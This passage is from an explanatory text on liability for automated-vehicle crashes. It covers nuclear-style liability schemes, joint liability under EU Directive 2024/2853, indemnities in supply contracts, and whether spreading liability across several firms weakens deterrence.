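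Having one payer, as the nuclear schemes do, would suit car crashes well because the victim would know immediately where to claim. Many countries also cap the nuclear operator's liability because one accident could bankrupt it, but a cap suits car crashes less, since most are small enough for ordinary insurance. Protecting suppliers from all liability, another feature of the nuclear schemes, would be a mistake if a cheap improvement to a camera could prevent many injuries.

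A faulty update could make thousands of cars fail at once, and 2,000 crashes at $100,000 each would cost $200 million. A company with a small fleet might not have that much insurance, and the shared second layer would make its rivals help pay the rest. They would object to paying for its mistake, but they would also gain a reason to check on one another. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect each other's plants.

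### Several liable firms under the European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), whose presumptions help victims prove a defect, also makes several firms liable to the victim at once. Article 8 identifies them. Applied to an automated car, it works like this:

| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| Carmaker | Liable for the car, including defective parts and software built in under its control |
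| Maker of a defective part | Also liable, unless the defect came from the carmaker's design or instructions |
| Map or traffic-data service | Can count as the maker of a part, if the car needs the service to perform one of its functions |
| Importer | Also liable if the carmaker is outside the EU |
| Robotaxi firm that develops its own system | Counts as a manufacturer, even if it never sells a car |
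| Firm that substantially modifies a car and puts it back into service | Counts as a manufacturer if the original one did not control the change |
| Ordinary fleet operator or road authority | Not covered; national law decides |

Under Article 12, all the firms liable under the directive are jointly and severally liable to the victim. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a firm's liability. If the pedestrian proves that the car was defective, she can therefore collect the whole $1 million from the carmaker, including the bankrupt supplier's 30% and the careless operator's 20%. The carmaker can then pursue the operator for $200,000 under national law. Only her own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce what the pedestrian receives.

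If the carmaker is bankrupt as well, Article 8 lets countries compensate the victim from a fund, "preferably not funded by public revenue", but doesn't require them to create one. A victim whose only solvent defendant is an ordinary fleet operator therefore depends on national law, such as Germany's strict liability for keepers.

Article 12 has a special rule for small software firms, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. If a start-up with 20 employees writes the module that recognises pedestrians, the carmaker can agree in the contract never to recover compensation from the start-up, and the directive makes that promise binding. Without this agreement, one serious crash could put the start-up out of business. The agreement does not stop an injured pedestrian from suing both companies.

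The rule makes it easier for carmakers to buy from start-ups, but it weakens a start-up's reason to test its software. A sensible carmaker would do more of the testing itself, since it will pay for the mistakes.

### How supply contracts move the cost

The firms can change which of them finally pays through an indemnity, a promise by one firm to cover another's losses. But Article 15 of the directive prevents them from using a contract to limit what they owe the victim.

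Suppose this time that the camera supplier is solvent, the manufacturer has paid the pedestrian $1 million, and the operator has reimbursed its $200,000. The remaining $800,000 depends on the supply contract:

| What the contract provides | Manufacturer bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each bears its own share | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Supplier covers every loss connected with the camera | Nothing | $800,000 |
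| Supplier's liability stops at $100,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| Manufacturer gives up its right to recover | $800,000 | Nothing |

Small differences in an indemnity's wording can greatly change how much a supplier owes. A promise to cover losses "connected with" the camera might make the supplier pay for the manufacturer's slow software too, because both contributed to the same crash. A promise limited to losses "caused by a defect in" the camera would probably cover much less. Courts often refuse to read an indemnity as covering a company's own negligence unless the contract is clear about it.

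An indemnity also protects the manufacturer only if the firm that gives it can pay. If the supplier is bankrupt, its $800,000 promise is nearly worthless, so a careful manufacturer also requires the supplier to keep insurance and to name the manufacturer in the policy.

Contracts have a large advantage over courts because firms can negotiate them before anything goes wrong, when they know which parts are risky and what it would cost to improve them. But the terms also depend on bargaining power. A large carmaker can push liability onto a small camera supplier that could never pay, while the only maker of a powerful chip can refuse to accept any. The weaker firm may then bear the cost instead of the firm that could have prevented the crash.

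### Whether spreading liability deters anyone

A serious objection to distributed liability is that if six parties each carry a small share, none of them has much reason to prevent a crash, and the victim exhausts herself pursuing claims against all six.

Dividing liability can weaken deterrence. Suppose correcting a faulty camera would have cost $600,000 and prevented $1 million of injuries. The manufacturer would have avoided $500,000 in liability, the supplier $300,000 and the operator $200,000. The correction was worth making, but no firm would have paid for it alone, because the cost exceeded each firm's share of the liability.

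The problem is smaller when each firm's share depends on its fault. If the manufacturer and the operator had been careful, the supplier would have been the only firm at fault and would have faced the full $1 million, so making the correction would have saved it money. Shares that ignore fault, such as those based on market share or membership of an enterprise, don't have this effect.

The firms can also agree to share the cost of the correction. If the manufacturer contributes $350,000 and the supplier $250,000, both save money. Such deals are realistic between two companies that already have a contract and work together regularly, but much less likely between a camera supplier and a road authority that have never dealt with each other.

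A simpler way to ease the burden on the victim is to let her claim from one payer and have the others settle their shares afterwards. Suppose expert evidence against each firm costs $50,000. A victim with a $100,000 loss could not afford to prove three separate cases, but she might be able to afford one. If the payer is an insurer that owes her the money without proof of a defect, as in Britain, she needs no expert on the car's design. The payer must be easy to find and able to pay, so the insurer of the car that hit her is a better choice than a manufacturer on another continent.

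Paying the victim first does not by itself restore the incentives. A manufacturer that pays $1 million and then recovers half of it has lost only $500,000, so it still would not on its own spend $600,000 on the camera. The payer can do more about this than the victim can, because it sees many claims and can demand changes from its suppliers or raise the premium of a fleet that ignores warnings.

Settling the shares afterwards also costs money. If three firms each spend $15,000 arguing over a $20,000 claim, together they spend more than twice what the victim received. For claims of that size, a standing agreement like the one described earlier between insurers and a manufacturer would be cheaper, and the firms would argue about fault only for large losses and recurring defects.
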